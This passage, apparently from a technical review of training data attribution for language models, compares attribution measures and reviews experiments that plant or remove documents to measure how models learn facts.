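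A model may also need two documents stating a fact to learn it. If the corpus has four such documents and any two are enough, removing any one of them has no effect, and neither does adding any one of them to a corpus without the fact, even though the model learned the fact entirely from these four.

| Effect | Four documents, any one is enough | Two documents, both needed | Four documents, any two are enough |
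|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, each | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Add-one, each | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Random half (datamodel weight), each | 1/8 | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Shapley value, each | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Leave-fact-out, all together | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### The linear datamodeling score

Random subsets are also the basis of the most common test for attribution methods. A tracing method gives every training document a score for a given query. The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in *TRAK*, measures how well these scores predict the results of real retraining. Let A₁ to A_m be random subsets of the training set, and let s(d) be the score of document d for query q. Then

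LDS(q) = rank correlation, over j = 1 … m, between Σ s(d) for d in A_j and r(A_j)

In this formula, r is the expected output on q, such as recall. The rank correlation is 1 if the summed scores put the subsets in exactly the right order and about 0 if the scores are random. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the training data, trained five models on every subset, and averaged the LDS over 2,000 queries.

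The case for the LDS is that it tests a method against retrained models, without human judgment about which documents look relevant. The same 500 models can test any number of methods. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) lists the LDS and leave-one-out correlation as widely accepted measures, and Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) call the LDS standard in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*.

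Averaging five models doesn't remove all the training noise, so even perfect scores would have an LDS below 1. Vary and colleagues give the reduction for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation:

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of models per subset, and λ is the variance due to random seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the median estimate of λ was 3.43, so a perfect method would score about 0.77 with R = 5. For GPT-2 trained on Wikipedia text, λ was 0.39 and a perfect method would score about 0.96. Estimating λ from two models per subset and correcting for it matched the accuracy of the usual five-model procedure while using two to five times fewer training runs.

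This correction doesn't solve some problems for fact tracing. If four documents state a fact, about 6 of 100 random halves lack all of them. If ten documents state it, only 1 in 1,024 halves does, so in most sets of 100 models, every model was trained on the fact. The LDS then measures how well a method predicts small variations in the output of models that can all give the answer.

Those variations may have little to do with the documents on the fact. Suppose that 90% of the variance in the answer's log-probability comes from thousands of other documents, such as ones that affect how the model handles the question's format. The remaining 10% comes from the four documents that state the fact, and all effects are additive. A method that scores the other documents perfectly and gives the four a score of zero has a correlation of √0.9, or about 0.95, with the true outputs. If it gave each of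 the four the negative of its true score, the correlation would still be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Rank correlations would be almost the same, at about 0.94 and 0.79 by the conversion formula that Vary and colleagues use. A method can therefore have a high LDS and still completely misrank the few documents that fact tracing is meant to find.

There is some evidence of such a mismatch in practice. Park and colleagues report that their method predicts retrained outputs about as well as datamodels do. But on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between its scores and the datamodel weights was only 0.26, even among training images with nonzero datamodel weights. Some of this disagreement must be estimation noise in both sets of numbers, but two methods with a similar LDS can evidently rank individual examples very differently.

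*Concept-TRAK* (2025), which traces what image generators learn about visual concepts, rejects the LDS for a related reason. Many images of a concept remain after part of the data is removed, and the effect on the model rises sharply only once enough of them are missing. The paper describes the usual procedure as removing the *most influential* half of the data, but the half is random. This makes the objection stronger, because a random half leaves even more of the relevant images in place. The paper instead checks whether the top-ranked training images contain the concept, which has the same weakness as co-mention labels.

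Experimenters who plant their own documents can do better by keeping the rest of the corpus in every run and randomizing only which planted documents are present. The other documents then add no variance. If the runs also cover several inclusion rates, some models will have seen none of the documents on a fact, some will have seen one, and some will have seen all of them.

### Which effect answers which question

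The leave-one-out effect measures whether a model would still know a fact if one article had been withheld from training. In the four-document example, it would. Of the effects discussed here, only this one compares the real training set with one that differs by a single document. It is still poor ground truth for attribution, because it treats every source of a well-documented fact as irrelevant. With the two pyramid texts it gives too much credit instead, since each publisher could claim all of the model's knowledge.

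"Who taught the model this fact?" has no single answer when the fact is overdetermined. The add-one effect identifies every document that could have taught the fact alone, which is a reasonable meaning of "proponent", but it misses documents that help only in combination. A random-half average detects both kinds and is positive for every fact document in the table. However, it describes models trained on half the data, and its size depends as much on the number of other sources as on the document itself.

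None of these effects describes how one particular model learned the fact. Suppose that in one run the model learned it from the second document, and the other three came too late to matter. Expected recall loses this information because it averages over seeds, and so over training orders. Ilyas and colleagues say that datamodels describe everything a training procedure might produce from a dataset. A developer investigating a complaint about one answer from a released model may want something more specific than these averages.

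For deletion, the relevant effect is leave-fact-out, which is safe to use even when sources are redundant. It may call for removing more than necessary, since deleting one of the two pyramid texts, for example, would be enough. Ilyas and colleagues define the *data support* of a prediction as the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes the model get it wrong. In the table's three cases, the data support contains four, one and three documents, respectively. They searched for such sets by removing the images with the largest datamodel weights, then retrained to check. For a fifth of 300 test images, they estimated that removing fewer than 40 of the 50,000 training images would be enough. Retraining confirmed the estimated sets for over 90% of the 300. This suggests that datamodels can be used in fact tracing to propose which documents to delete, as long as the result is checked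 by retraining.

Values used to share credit or payment should add up to the total effect. Shapley values always do. The random-half averages in the table add up to 1/2, 1 and 3/2, although the total effect is exactly 1 in each case. But when copying is easy, a publisher can increase its Shapley share by duplicating its documents. If one of four publishers adds a second copy of its document, there are five sufficient documents with a value of 1/5 each, and that publisher's share rises from 1/4 to 2/5. Treating all of a publisher's documents as one unit would prevent this.

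Shapley values are also less robust to noise. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) compares a family of such averages by how much noise in the measured outputs each can tolerate before any two examples swap places in the ranking. The Banzhaf value, which is the random-half average, tolerates the most. It is therefore the better choice for ranking documents when runs are noisy, while the Shapley value is better for dividing a sum of money.

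Leave-fact-out is the strongest candidate for the main standard for planted facts. Its effect is 1 in all three columns of the table, however the documents relate to one another, and it doesn't assume that effects add up. For a redundant fact, its effect is also far larger than any leave-one-out effect, so it is much easier to distinguish from the differences between two runs on identical data. Leave-fact-out can't rank the documents within a group, so an experimenter who wants a ranking must also vary them individually. For real facts, it is also difficult to decide which documents belong in F.

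## Measuring a change in recall against training noise

After the treated and control runs finish, the experimenter has to choose what to compare. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) planted a passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented session pianist for the Beatles. An experimenter could ask both models which instrument Harrington played and compare their exact-match accuracy, or compare the log-probability each model gives to "piano" after the question. A third option is to compare the likelihood of the passage itself, measured as the average log-probability each model gives to its tokens. Speck and Shepard measured only the likelihood.

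Log-probabilities here are in nats, the unit that goes with the natural logarithm. A gain of 0.01 nats means a probability about 1% higher.

### Accuracy, answer probability and text likelihood

A model's answer becomes correct only when the right word becomes the most probable one. Suppose the control model gives "drums" a probability of 30% and the right answer, "piano", 1%, while the treated model gives "piano" 20%. The log-probability of "piano" is 3 nats higher, yet both models still answer "drums". If "piano" had gone from 29% to 31% instead, the gain would be only 0.07 nats, but accuracy on this question would go from 0 to 1. Log-probability is therefore better for detecting small effects, while accuracy better shows whether users would notice a difference.

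An answer can also become more probable for reasons unrelated to the fact. After training on many articles about musicians, a model may assign more probability to instrument names in general, so "piano" would gain along with "drums" and "guitar". Comparing the probability of the right answer with those of plausible wrong ones would reveal this.

The likelihood of a passage does not measure recall, although it is easy to compute and uses every token. The Harrington passage has 194 tokens and also covers his fee, albums, bankruptcy and death. If a model learned only that he was a pianist, and gained 3 nats on that one token, the average log-likelihood per token would rise by 0.015 nats. A model could gain more than that by learning the style of the prose, or by expecting Beatles albums to follow one another in a list, and still answer every question about Harrington wrongly.

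### Seeds, data order and hardware

Training noise affects all of these measures. In *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) compared this noise with the effect of removing a single training example. They trained small image classifiers on 150 handwritten digits or 500 photographs, left out one image at a time, and repeated the training ten times. For each pair of a training image and a test image, they computed a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the removal had no effect.

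With the digits, the average p-value was 0.025 when only the order of the data varied and 0.331 when the starting numbers varied. With the photographs, the averages were 0.487 and 0.692. Most effects of single photographs were therefore indistinguishable from noise, though a few pairs had a consistent effect under every seed. If no image had any effect, a well-calibrated test would average 0.5, so 0.692 suggests that this test overstates the noise. This is probably because the variance formula compares runs with different starting numbers, even though Nguyen and colleagues had pairs of runs with the same ones.

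Language models vary less between seeds on broad measures. *PolyPythias* (2025), a collection of pretraining runs with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, shows largely stable behaviour with some exceptions. But a stable average doesn't imply stable recall of a particular fact. A document can also make recall more variable from seed to seed without changing its average, which is why *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) defines influence as a difference between two distributions of outcomes.

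Fixing the seed leaves one source of noise, the hardware. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. In arithmetic with three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum across thousands of parallel units, and different processors split it differently.

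Software settings can make a run repeatable on one type of GPU, but not across types. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different GPU types can have similar overall accuracy but very different individual predictions. Recall of a single fact is an individual prediction, so this variation matters more for fact tracing than for benchmark scores.

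Hardware noise can be removed entirely. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, fixed the order of every sum when they pretrained a model with 1.6 billion parameters, which made training somewhat slower. Anyone can replay a training step on a different kind of processor and get the same result to the last bit. Their data order also doesn't depend on the number of GPUs. In principle, another team could swap some documents, train again on its own hardware and use the released model as an exact control. Larger developers can do something similar in-house. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model, is deterministic from end to end.

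### Three remedies and the minimum detectable effect

A bit-identical pair consists of two runs whose parameters agree exactly until the first planted document. Any later difference is caused by the planting, but it may not be caused by what the document said, since even a meaningless change to the data would make the two runs diverge. Repeating the pair under several seeds averages out the part of the difference that is accidental.

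Some of the difference may appear under every seed but not be specific to the planted documents. For example, training on them may make all texts in a similar style more likely. An experimenter can write or collect a second set of similar documents, hold them out of training, and measure how much their likelihood changes. Subtracting that change leaves what the model learned from the planted documents in particular.

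An experiment that finds no difference has to be clear about how large a difference it could have found. The minimum detectable effect, or MDE, is the smallest true effect that it would detect with a chosen probability, usually 80%, at a chosen significance level, usually 5%. If s is the standard deviation of the measured difference across n pairs, then for large n

MDE ≈ 2.8 · s / √n

With only eight pairs the factor is about 3.3, because s itself is uncertain. Halving the MDE takes about four times as many pairs.

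### One passage, seen once

Speck and Shepard trained 32 models from scratch, each with 124 million parameters and the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Each run covered 2.5 billion tokens of web text in 9,536 steps, with a batch of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens at each step. At step 200, when the learning rate (which scales the parameter changes) reached its maximum, they replaced one row of the batch.

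In eight runs, the new row contained the Harrington passage. In another eight, it contained a true passage of the same length about Jimmie Nicol, who stood in for Ringo Starr in 1964. In eight more, it contained random characters, and in the last eight, no row was replaced. All four conditions used the same eight seeds, and for each seed a digital fingerprint confirmed that the four models had identical parameters at step 199.

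Models trained on the Harrington passage were compared with models trained on the Nicol passage to measure the effect of each passage. Both groups had a planted row, and the rows were identical outside the 194 tokens, so any general effect of a planted row cancels out.

| Passage | Gain after 50 steps | Difference at the end | p at the end | MDE at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington (invented) | 0.039 | +0.0095 | 0.25 | 0.025 |
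| Nicol (true) | 0.044 | −0.0093 | 0.71 | 0.079 |

The values are in nats per token. After fifty steps, the gain was positive in all eight seeds for both passages, so these small models learned something from a single exposure. By the end of training, the gain was no longer detectable for either passage.

The final result is much less informative for Nicol than for Harrington. The published MDEs imply 95% confidence intervals of about −0.008 to +0.027 nats for Harrington and −0.067 to +0.048 nats for Nicol. The early Harrington gain of 0.039 nats lies outside its interval, so at least some of it probably faded. The early Nicol gain of 0.044 nats lies inside its interval, and the experiment would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting that gain even if it had lasted in full.

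*Learned, Then Lost* is therefore a somewhat stronger title than the data support. For Harrington, the best estimate is that about a quarter of the early gain remained, but the data are also consistent with none remaining. Distinguishing between these possibilities would take about 40 seeds. The average over 194 tokens could also hide a narrower effect, such as the gain of 3 nats on one token in the example above. Speck and Shepard reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis on only the 105 to 113 content tokens, but they didn't ask the models any questions.

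The conditions also made a lasting effect less likely. The passage appeared once, 2% of the way into training, in a very small model that then trained on another 2.4 billion tokens. The null result may not hold for a larger model, or for a document seen near the end of training.

The runs with no planted row were poor controls, and using them alone might have led someone to credit a passage with an effect it didn't have. When Speck and Shepard compared planted runs with unplanted ones at the end of training, the largest difference in passage likelihood was 0.052 nats, in the same direction in all eight seeds, on a passage those planted runs had never seen. They attribute the difference to drift shared by all runs with a planted row.

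The runs also drifted apart despite their matched start. At step 210, the ordinary training loss of a planted run and its untouched counterpart differed by less than 0.0001 nats on average. By step 300 the difference was about 0.01. At the end of training, the parameters of the two models were 44% as far apart as those of models with different seeds. Planting random characters moved the parameters as far as planting prose did, so the distance between parameters doesn't show what a model learned from a document.

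Speck and Shepard had preregistered a different main test, of whether the invented and true passages affect the final model differently. They measured how far the prediction error rises along the straight line between the parameters of a planted model and those of its untouched counterpart. The two passages differed by 0.0068 on this measure, below the MDE of 0.032. Sharing a seed made this comparison hardly any more precise. They conclude that more passages would be a better use of compute than more seeds, because testing one passage of each kind can't show whether the results hold for others.

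### Thousands of documents in one run

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured much smaller effects with a single treated run by planting thousands of documents in its training data. They wanted to know whether one can tell from a finished model that it trained on a given document. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2). Its training consisted of 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 50 billion tokens of mid-training, a final stage in which the learning rate falls steadily to zero. AI2 has published the data, the seed and the resulting model, so its own mid-training run could serve as the control.

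The design has four steps.

1. Collect documents, mostly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, and sort them into 7,814 pairs of the same kind and similar length that the model found about equally hard to predict before mid-training.
2. Flip a coin for each pair to decide which document goes into training and which stays out.
3. Repeat the mid-training with AI2's data in AI2's order, but with the chosen documents in place of 0.197% of the original text blocks.
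4. Score every document under both models.

If L is the average log-probability per token, the gain of a document d and the estimated effect are

gain(d) = L(d, treated model) − L(d, control model)

effect = average over pairs of [ gain(planted document) − gain(held-out partner) ]

The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs in which the planted document appeared once and a search of the earlier training data found no copied passage of 40 words or more. The effect was +0.0221 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.0212 to 0.0229). In 85.4% of pairs, the planted document gained more than its partner.

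The differences between partners had a standard deviation of 0.0309, which gives an MDE of about 0.0012 nats by the formula above. That is a twentieth of the best MDE in the GPT-2 experiment, and it required one new training run instead of 32. The effect is 0.71 standard deviations, so 13 pairs would be enough to detect it with 80% power in a one-sided test.

The effect measured here is an average over documents. For a single document, the variation between pairs is larger than the effect. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of held-out documents would catch only 3.8% of the planted ones. The design can show that documents of a certain kind have a measurable effect, but an experimenter would still need repeated runs to find out what one particular document did. Because there is only one treated run, the narrow confidence interval doesn't account for how the effect might vary across seeds.

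The choice of control run made little difference as long as its data were the same. AI2 had also released a run with a different seed, and therefore a different data order. With that run as the control, the effect was again +0.0221, and the number of pairs needed for 80% power rose only from 13 to 14. The number rose to 87 when the control was the model from before mid-training.

### Copies, forgetting and post-training

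Some of the arXiv papers appeared up to 32 times in the treated run. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies over this range.

| Copies | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect (nats per token) | 0.0232 | 0.0396 | 0.0802 | 0.1593 | 0.3281 | 0.7258 |
| Effect per copy | 0.023 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.021 | 0.023 |

This is very different from the case of the four interchangeable documents, where every leave-one-out effect is zero. Here, removing one of 32 copies would probably change the measure about as much as removing the only copy. Overdetermination may therefore occur mainly when the measure is accuracy, or when the answer's probability is already close to 100%. But the copies here were identical, and the measure was the likelihood of the copied text, so the effects of 32 different articles that state the same fact may not necessarily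 add up in the same way.

The effects in the table are also far from recall. Even after 32 copies, the average token was only about twice as probable as without them. An answer that started at 0.1% would reach only about 0.2% if it gained as much as the average token. Names and dates may gain more, but Banaei and colleagues didn't measure that.

One exploratory result suggests that much of the effect is specific to wording and format. After text derived from the LaTeX source of 271 papers was planted, the effect on text extracted from the same papers' PDF files was 35% of the effect on the LaTeX version, with a wide confidence interval from 10% to 53%. A question about one of these papers would differ from the planted text far more than a PDF extract does.

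At the end of mid-training, documents from early and late in the stage had about the same effect, roughly 0.018 nats, but checkpoints saved during the stage show that the model had forgotten much more of the early ones. For documents planted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates, the effect peaked at 0.084 nats and 21% of the peak survived. For those planted after update 20,000, the effect peaked at only 0.022 nats, because the learning rate was lower by then, and 82% survived. The surviving shares are upper limits, since the first checkpoint after a planting came about 500 updates late on average and missed the true peak.

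Similar forgetting would be enough to explain the null result for the Harrington passage. If 21% of the passage's early gain had remained, the final gain would be about 0.008 nats, which is close to the measured 0.0095 nats and only a third of the MDE.

Banaei and colleagues then put both models through AI2's post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant by training on example conversations, on preferences between answers, and on tasks with checkable solutions. The average effect was 70% of its earlier size after the example conversations, 90% after the preference training and 89% at the end. The effects of individual documents changed much more. Effects for the same pairs before and after post-training had a correlation of only 0.32, so a planted document that had a large effect in the mid-trained model may not have one in the released assistant.

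### Spillover

Documents that neither model had trained on also became more likely in the treated model. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, nearly twice the 0.0232 that papers gained from being planted. This is spillover, a change in the model's behaviour on documents or facts that the experimenters didn't plant or remove.

| Source | Gain of held-out documents | Extra gain of planted documents | Total gain of planted documents | Spillover as share of total |
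|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.065 | 64% |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.029 | 37% |
| StackExchange posts | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 21% |

Comparing only the treated model with the control would show a gain of about 0.065 nats on a planted arXiv paper, but about two-thirds of that gain would have occurred without the paper. Comparing across sources is worse. Banaei and colleagues compared held-out StackExchange posts with 13 arXiv papers they had never planted, and the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Using more papers doesn't help, because the shift is the same for every paper and doesn't average out.

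The most likely cause is training on similar text. arXiv papers made up 60.8 million of the 67.3 million planted tokens, and arXiv had by far the largest spillover. The two runs also differed in hardware, with 16 GPUs for the treated run and 256 for AI2's, and used different software for some of the same operations. Banaei and colleagues can't rule out that these differences contributed. The differences would affect both members of a pair in much the same way, so the matched partners protect the main estimate against them too.

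Whether to subtract spillover depends on the question, because spillover is itself an effect of the planted documents. If S is the whole planted collection, its effect is the raw difference between the two models, including spillover. If the question is what one paper contributed, the raw difference also includes the influence of thousands of other papers. The within-pair estimate removes the shared part of that influence, but it is still an average over documents that were planted together with thousands of others.

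For planted facts, the equivalent of a held-out document is a held-out fact. An experimenter would invent twice as many facts as needed, write articles for all of them, plant half at random and ask the models about every one:

effect on recall = change in recall of planted facts − change in recall of held-out facts

Each change is the treated model's recall minus the control's. If the treated model has only become better at the question format, or more inclined to answer with an invented-sounding name, its recall of held-out facts will also improve. The held-out half must not share any facts with the planted half, because subtracting its change would then remove part of the real effect.

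### From likelihood to recall

The GPT-2 and OLMo 2 experiments controlled noise carefully but didn't test recall. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) reports an earlier experiment that came closer to testing recall but had weaker controls. Hoyeon Chang, Park and colleagues, who are not the team that traced facts in web text, had GPT-4 write 120 passages about fictional subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They planted these in the training data while continuing the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters.

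For each passage, they wrote 15 unfinished sentences and measured the log-probability of the correct ending. Five of the sentences came from the passage itself, five were paraphrases, and five were meant to require combining several statements. Forty passages appeared ten times in the same words, 100 training steps apart. Another forty appeared ten times in different words, and the last forty appeared only once.

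The probability of the right endings jumped after each exposure and then declined. The gain was largest for sentences from the passage, smaller for paraphrases and smallest for sentences that combined statements. When the wording varied between exposures, the gap between original sentences and paraphrases almost disappeared, so text likelihood was a much better measure of whether the model knew the content. Exact repetition gave larger gains at first but faster forgetting, and the two conditions ended about level.

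In the 7-billion-parameter model, every tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last exposure removed roughly a quarter of the gain. If this trend continued far beyond the 1,500 steps that Hoyeon Chang and colleagues observed, about 14% of the gain would remain after 30 billion tokens. The OLMo 2 experiment found that 19% remained after about that many tokens, which is fairly close for two studies with different models and measures.

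Hoyeon Chang and colleagues used the same model just before the first planted passage as their baseline. The sudden jumps are still convincing, because nothing else in the data arrived on that schedule. The gain that remained hundreds of steps later is harder to interpret, because it includes whatever the model learned from ordinary text in the meantime and any spillover from the other planted passages, at least 40 of which entered training together. Some of the sentence endings also test little knowledge. For example, one sentence says that certain measures safeguarded the welfare of "Mars' inhabitants", an ending a model could partly guess. As the researchers acknowledge, they never had the models generate answers, so we don't know how many of the facts a user could have got out of them.

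Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, later improved on several of these points. They had a language model paraphrase four of the fictional passages 10,000 times each, and planted the paraphrases throughout a pretraining run of 210 billion tokens. Their control was an OLMo 2 model with the same initial weights and data order. At the end of training, the model trained on the paraphrases gave the right answers to their test questions an average probability of only 0.05, but when asked to produce answers, it got 25% of factual questions about the passages right. A rule that counts a fact as known only above a probability of 50% could easily have missed most of what the model could answer.

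The probability test had only 16 questions. If the 25% comes from the same questions, it is four right answers, and chance could easily move it by 10 percentage points. Bordt and Pawelczyk also adjusted the number of planted texts every 1,000 steps to keep the probability close to a target. The number of documents therefore depended on what the model had already learned, so the experiment can't show how much each additional document would have raised recall. It also had no held-out fictional passages, though spillover is probably small for questions this specific.

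## Retraining after removing the documents that mention a fact

Real facts are learned from documents that nobody planted, so an experimenter who wants to measure the effect of those documents has to decide which ones to remove. Co-mention labels provide a list. The experimenter removes every document on it, retrains the model and tests whether the model still recalls the fact. If the list contains the documents the model learned from, the retrained model should fail to recall it. The difference in recall between the original and retrained models is a leave-fact-out effect, with the labelled documents standing in for F, the documents that state the fact.

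### Fine-tuning without the labelled proponents

In *TRAK*, Park and colleagues ran this test on FTRACE-TREX. They fine-tuned mT5-small, which has 300 million parameters, and picked 50 facts that it answered correctly only after fine-tuning. They then made three reduced training sets: one without any labelled proponents of the 50 facts, one without the 500 examples that BM25 ranked highest for each fact, and one without the 500 that TRAK ranked highest for each fact. They retrained on each set and averaged the results over eight models.

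| Removed examples | MRR against the labels | Number removed | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled proponents | – | 10,780 | 12 points |
| BM25's top 500 per fact | 0.77 | 18,146 | 10 points |
| TRAK's top 500 per fact | 0.42 | 17,914 | 34 points |

The retrained models still got 88% of the facts right without the examples that supposedly taught those facts. BM25 was much better than TRAK at finding labelled proponents, but removing the examples BM25 chose reduced accuracy the least. Park and colleagues conclude that TRAK's low retrieval score is an artifact of the benchmark.

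The removed sets differed in size, which matters only for the comparison between TRAK's set and the labelled set. BM25's set was slightly larger than TRAK's but caused less than a third of the drop, so size can't explain that gap. The labelled set was 40% smaller than TRAK's. If the drop grew in proportion to the number of examples removed, a labelled set as large as TRAK's would have caused a drop of about 20 points, still well short of TRAK's 34.

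The baseline is a bigger problem. Park and colleagues compared the retrained models with an accuracy of 100%, because they had selected the 50 facts for being ones the original model got right. But Yu and colleagues found that changing the seed alone can lower accuracy by about 14 points. If the same loss applied here, the drops for the labelled proponents and for BM25 would disappear, and TRAK's would shrink to about 20 points. That would strengthen the paper's case against the labels but weaken its case for TRAK.

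### The same test with equal budgets

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with both problems fixed. They fine-tuned mT5-small for 60,000 steps, which raised its accuracy on all the queries from 10.7% to 33.7%. From the 8,437 facts it had newly learned, they drew 50 that it could already answer halfway through training, to avoid facts it had only guessed by luck near the end. The 50 facts had 11,522 labelled proponents, or about 230 each.

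Yu and colleagues then removed the same number of examples for every method, either 2,000, 5,000 or 11,522. They cycled through the facts, removing the next-ranked example for each, until they reached that number. They retrained with eight new seeds, trained a control with nothing removed on the same seeds, and took the difference between the two results for each seed.

They tested each gradient-based method twice, once as published and once with the log-odds gradients that had helped on CATT. These gradients restore the weight of answers the model already gives with confidence. The model had seen the training data about five times, so it may well now answer confidently on the examples it learned most from, and the usual score gives those examples almost no weight. TRAK already computes log-odds gradients but then multiplies each score by one minus the average probability of the example's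 answer tokens, so its second version only omits that multiplication.

The table shows the results at the largest budget, where every set is as large as the full set of labelled proponents. Drops are in percentage points, with one standard error.

| Removed examples | Share of a fact's proponents removed | Drop on the 50 facts | Drop on other facts with the same relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled proponents | 100% | 9 ± 3 | 1.1 |
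| BM25 | 76% | 15 ± 5 | 2.4 |
| TRAK, as published | 13% | 8 ± 2 | 4.2 |
| TRAK, log-odds | 24% | 40 ± 4 | 11.7 |
| EK-FAC, as published | 17% | 30 ± 2 | 10.9 |
| EK-FAC, log-odds | 27% | 44 ± 2 | 15.3 |
| Gradient dot product, as published | 8% | 7 ± 3 | 3.1 |
| Gradient dot product, log-odds | 17% | 22 ± 3 | 8.4 |

Scoring each example by only its ten highest-scoring tokens made the drop slightly larger still, at 46 points for EK-FAC and 23 for the dot product. This change had mattered a great deal on CATT, but here nearly all of the improvement came from changing the loss.

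Again, removing the labelled proponents had little effect. About 230 pieces of supposed evidence were removed for each fact, and the retrained model still answered roughly three-quarters of the questions correctly. Removing just the first 2,000 examples on EK-FAC's improved list, or 40 per fact, lowered accuracy by 20 points. So the examples that most affected the retrained models' answers were mostly not the labelled ones.

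The 9-point figure is uncertain because Yu and colleagues reused older runs for the labelled proponents and BM25, and had only three seeds for each at this budget. A 95% confidence interval for the labelled proponents runs from about −4 to 22 points, which is compatible with no effect but not with the 40 points or more that the best methods achieved. The interval for BM25 runs from about −7 to 37 points, so its exact place in the ranking is unclear.

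The repetition does not support the original claim that TRAK finds more important examples than the labels do. Removing the examples chosen by TRAK as published caused a drop of 8 points, about the same as removing the labelled proponents, and TRAK did clearly better than the labels only after the change of loss. Subtracting 14 points from the original drop of 34 explains much of the difference between the two studies, but not all. Park and colleagues also removed more examples and averaged TRAK's scores over ten models, while Yu and colleagues computed them from one.

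The last column of the table measures spillover to 5,797 other newly learned facts that share a relation with one of the 50, such as other people's citizenships. Removing the examples chosen by the gradient-based methods also reduced recall of these facts, by up to 15 points, while recall of facts with unrelated relations changed by at most 4 points. Yu and colleagues infer that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the model what answers to a certain kind of question usually look like. Such examples do cause recall, but few people would call them the source of a particular fact.

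Subtracting the same-relation drop gives a rough estimate of the damage specific to the 50 facts. This is about 28 points for TRAK, 29 for EK-FAC with log-odds, 14 for the dot product, 13 for BM25 and 8 for the labelled proponents. On this measure, the dot product no longer has a meaningful advantage over BM25, but TRAK and EK-FAC still find examples far more important than the labelled ones.

Removing the most damaging list of documents still left the models able to recall about 40% of the 50 facts, compared with 86% in the control. The pretrained model had recalled none of them, so removing less than 1% of the fine-tuning data undid about half of the gain from fine-tuning.

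### Pretraining without the co-mentions

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a large amount of text, so removing fine-tuning examples can't show where the model first learned a fact. That requires pretraining a model without the documents that mention the fact.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, first measured a correlation between a model's accuracy on trivia questions and the number of relevant pretraining documents. They used entity-linking software to count, for each question, the documents in several pretraining collections that mention both the question's main entity and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such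 documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000.

Human raters in a similar test did best on the questions with the fewest documents, so rare questions are probably not just harder. To test causation more directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte collection of English web text. They then grouped the trivia questions by their number of co-mentions (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and drew 100 questions from each group. They deleted every co-mention of those questions and trained a second model on the remaining text.

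The two models did about equally badly on questions with few co-mentions, but the second did much worse than the first on questions with many. So co-mentions together help a model learn common facts.

The experiment has a confound. The deletions removed about 30% of C4, and both models passed over their data once, so the retrained model had proportionally fewer training steps and was somewhat worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues try to address this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a weaker model would do worse on those questions too. A better comparison would be with equally popular questions whose documents stayed in, or with a model trained on a random 70% of C4.

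Accuracy on rare questions was near zero to begin with and couldn't fall much, so the small difference there doesn't show that their documents had no effect. Almost all of the deleted text came from the popular groups, since 100 questions with 10 to 100 co-mentions each account for at most 10,000 documents. The retrained model may therefore fail a question about one famous person or place because of documents deleted for a question about another.

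### Replaying a short stretch of pretraining

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) avoided most of these problems by retraining over only a small part of the run. They used the 1- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models, whose training data, data order and intermediate checkpoints are public. Their facts came from ParaRel, which combines Wikidata triples with sentence templates to form statements such as "Gabriel Axel is a citizen of Denmark". The model passes the test for a fact if it ranks the right answer above the other candidates for that relation.

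1. Find facts that the model first gets right at one checkpoint and still gets right at every later checkpoint tested.
2. Search the text between that checkpoint and an earlier one for documents that contain both the subject and the object.
3. Replace these documents with unrelated ones from the next stretch of training data. In over 96% of cases the replacement had exactly the same number of tokens.
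4. Go back to the earlier checkpoint and train over the altered stretch, with the original learning rates and with everything else in its original order.
5. Test the facts again.

They repeated every run five times, including a control run on the unaltered text, to allow for hardware noise. In a second version of the experiment, they replaced every document that mentioned *either* entity.

| Model and training steps replayed | Share of training so far | Facts in the co-mention test | Documents replaced, both entities | Documents replaced, either entity |
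|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, 1,500–2,000 | 25% | 121 | 2.9% | 24.0% |
| 1B, 2,500–3,000 | 17% | 367 | 4.7% | 35.0% |
| 7B, 2,000–2,150 | 7% | 272 | 2.2% | 43.7% |
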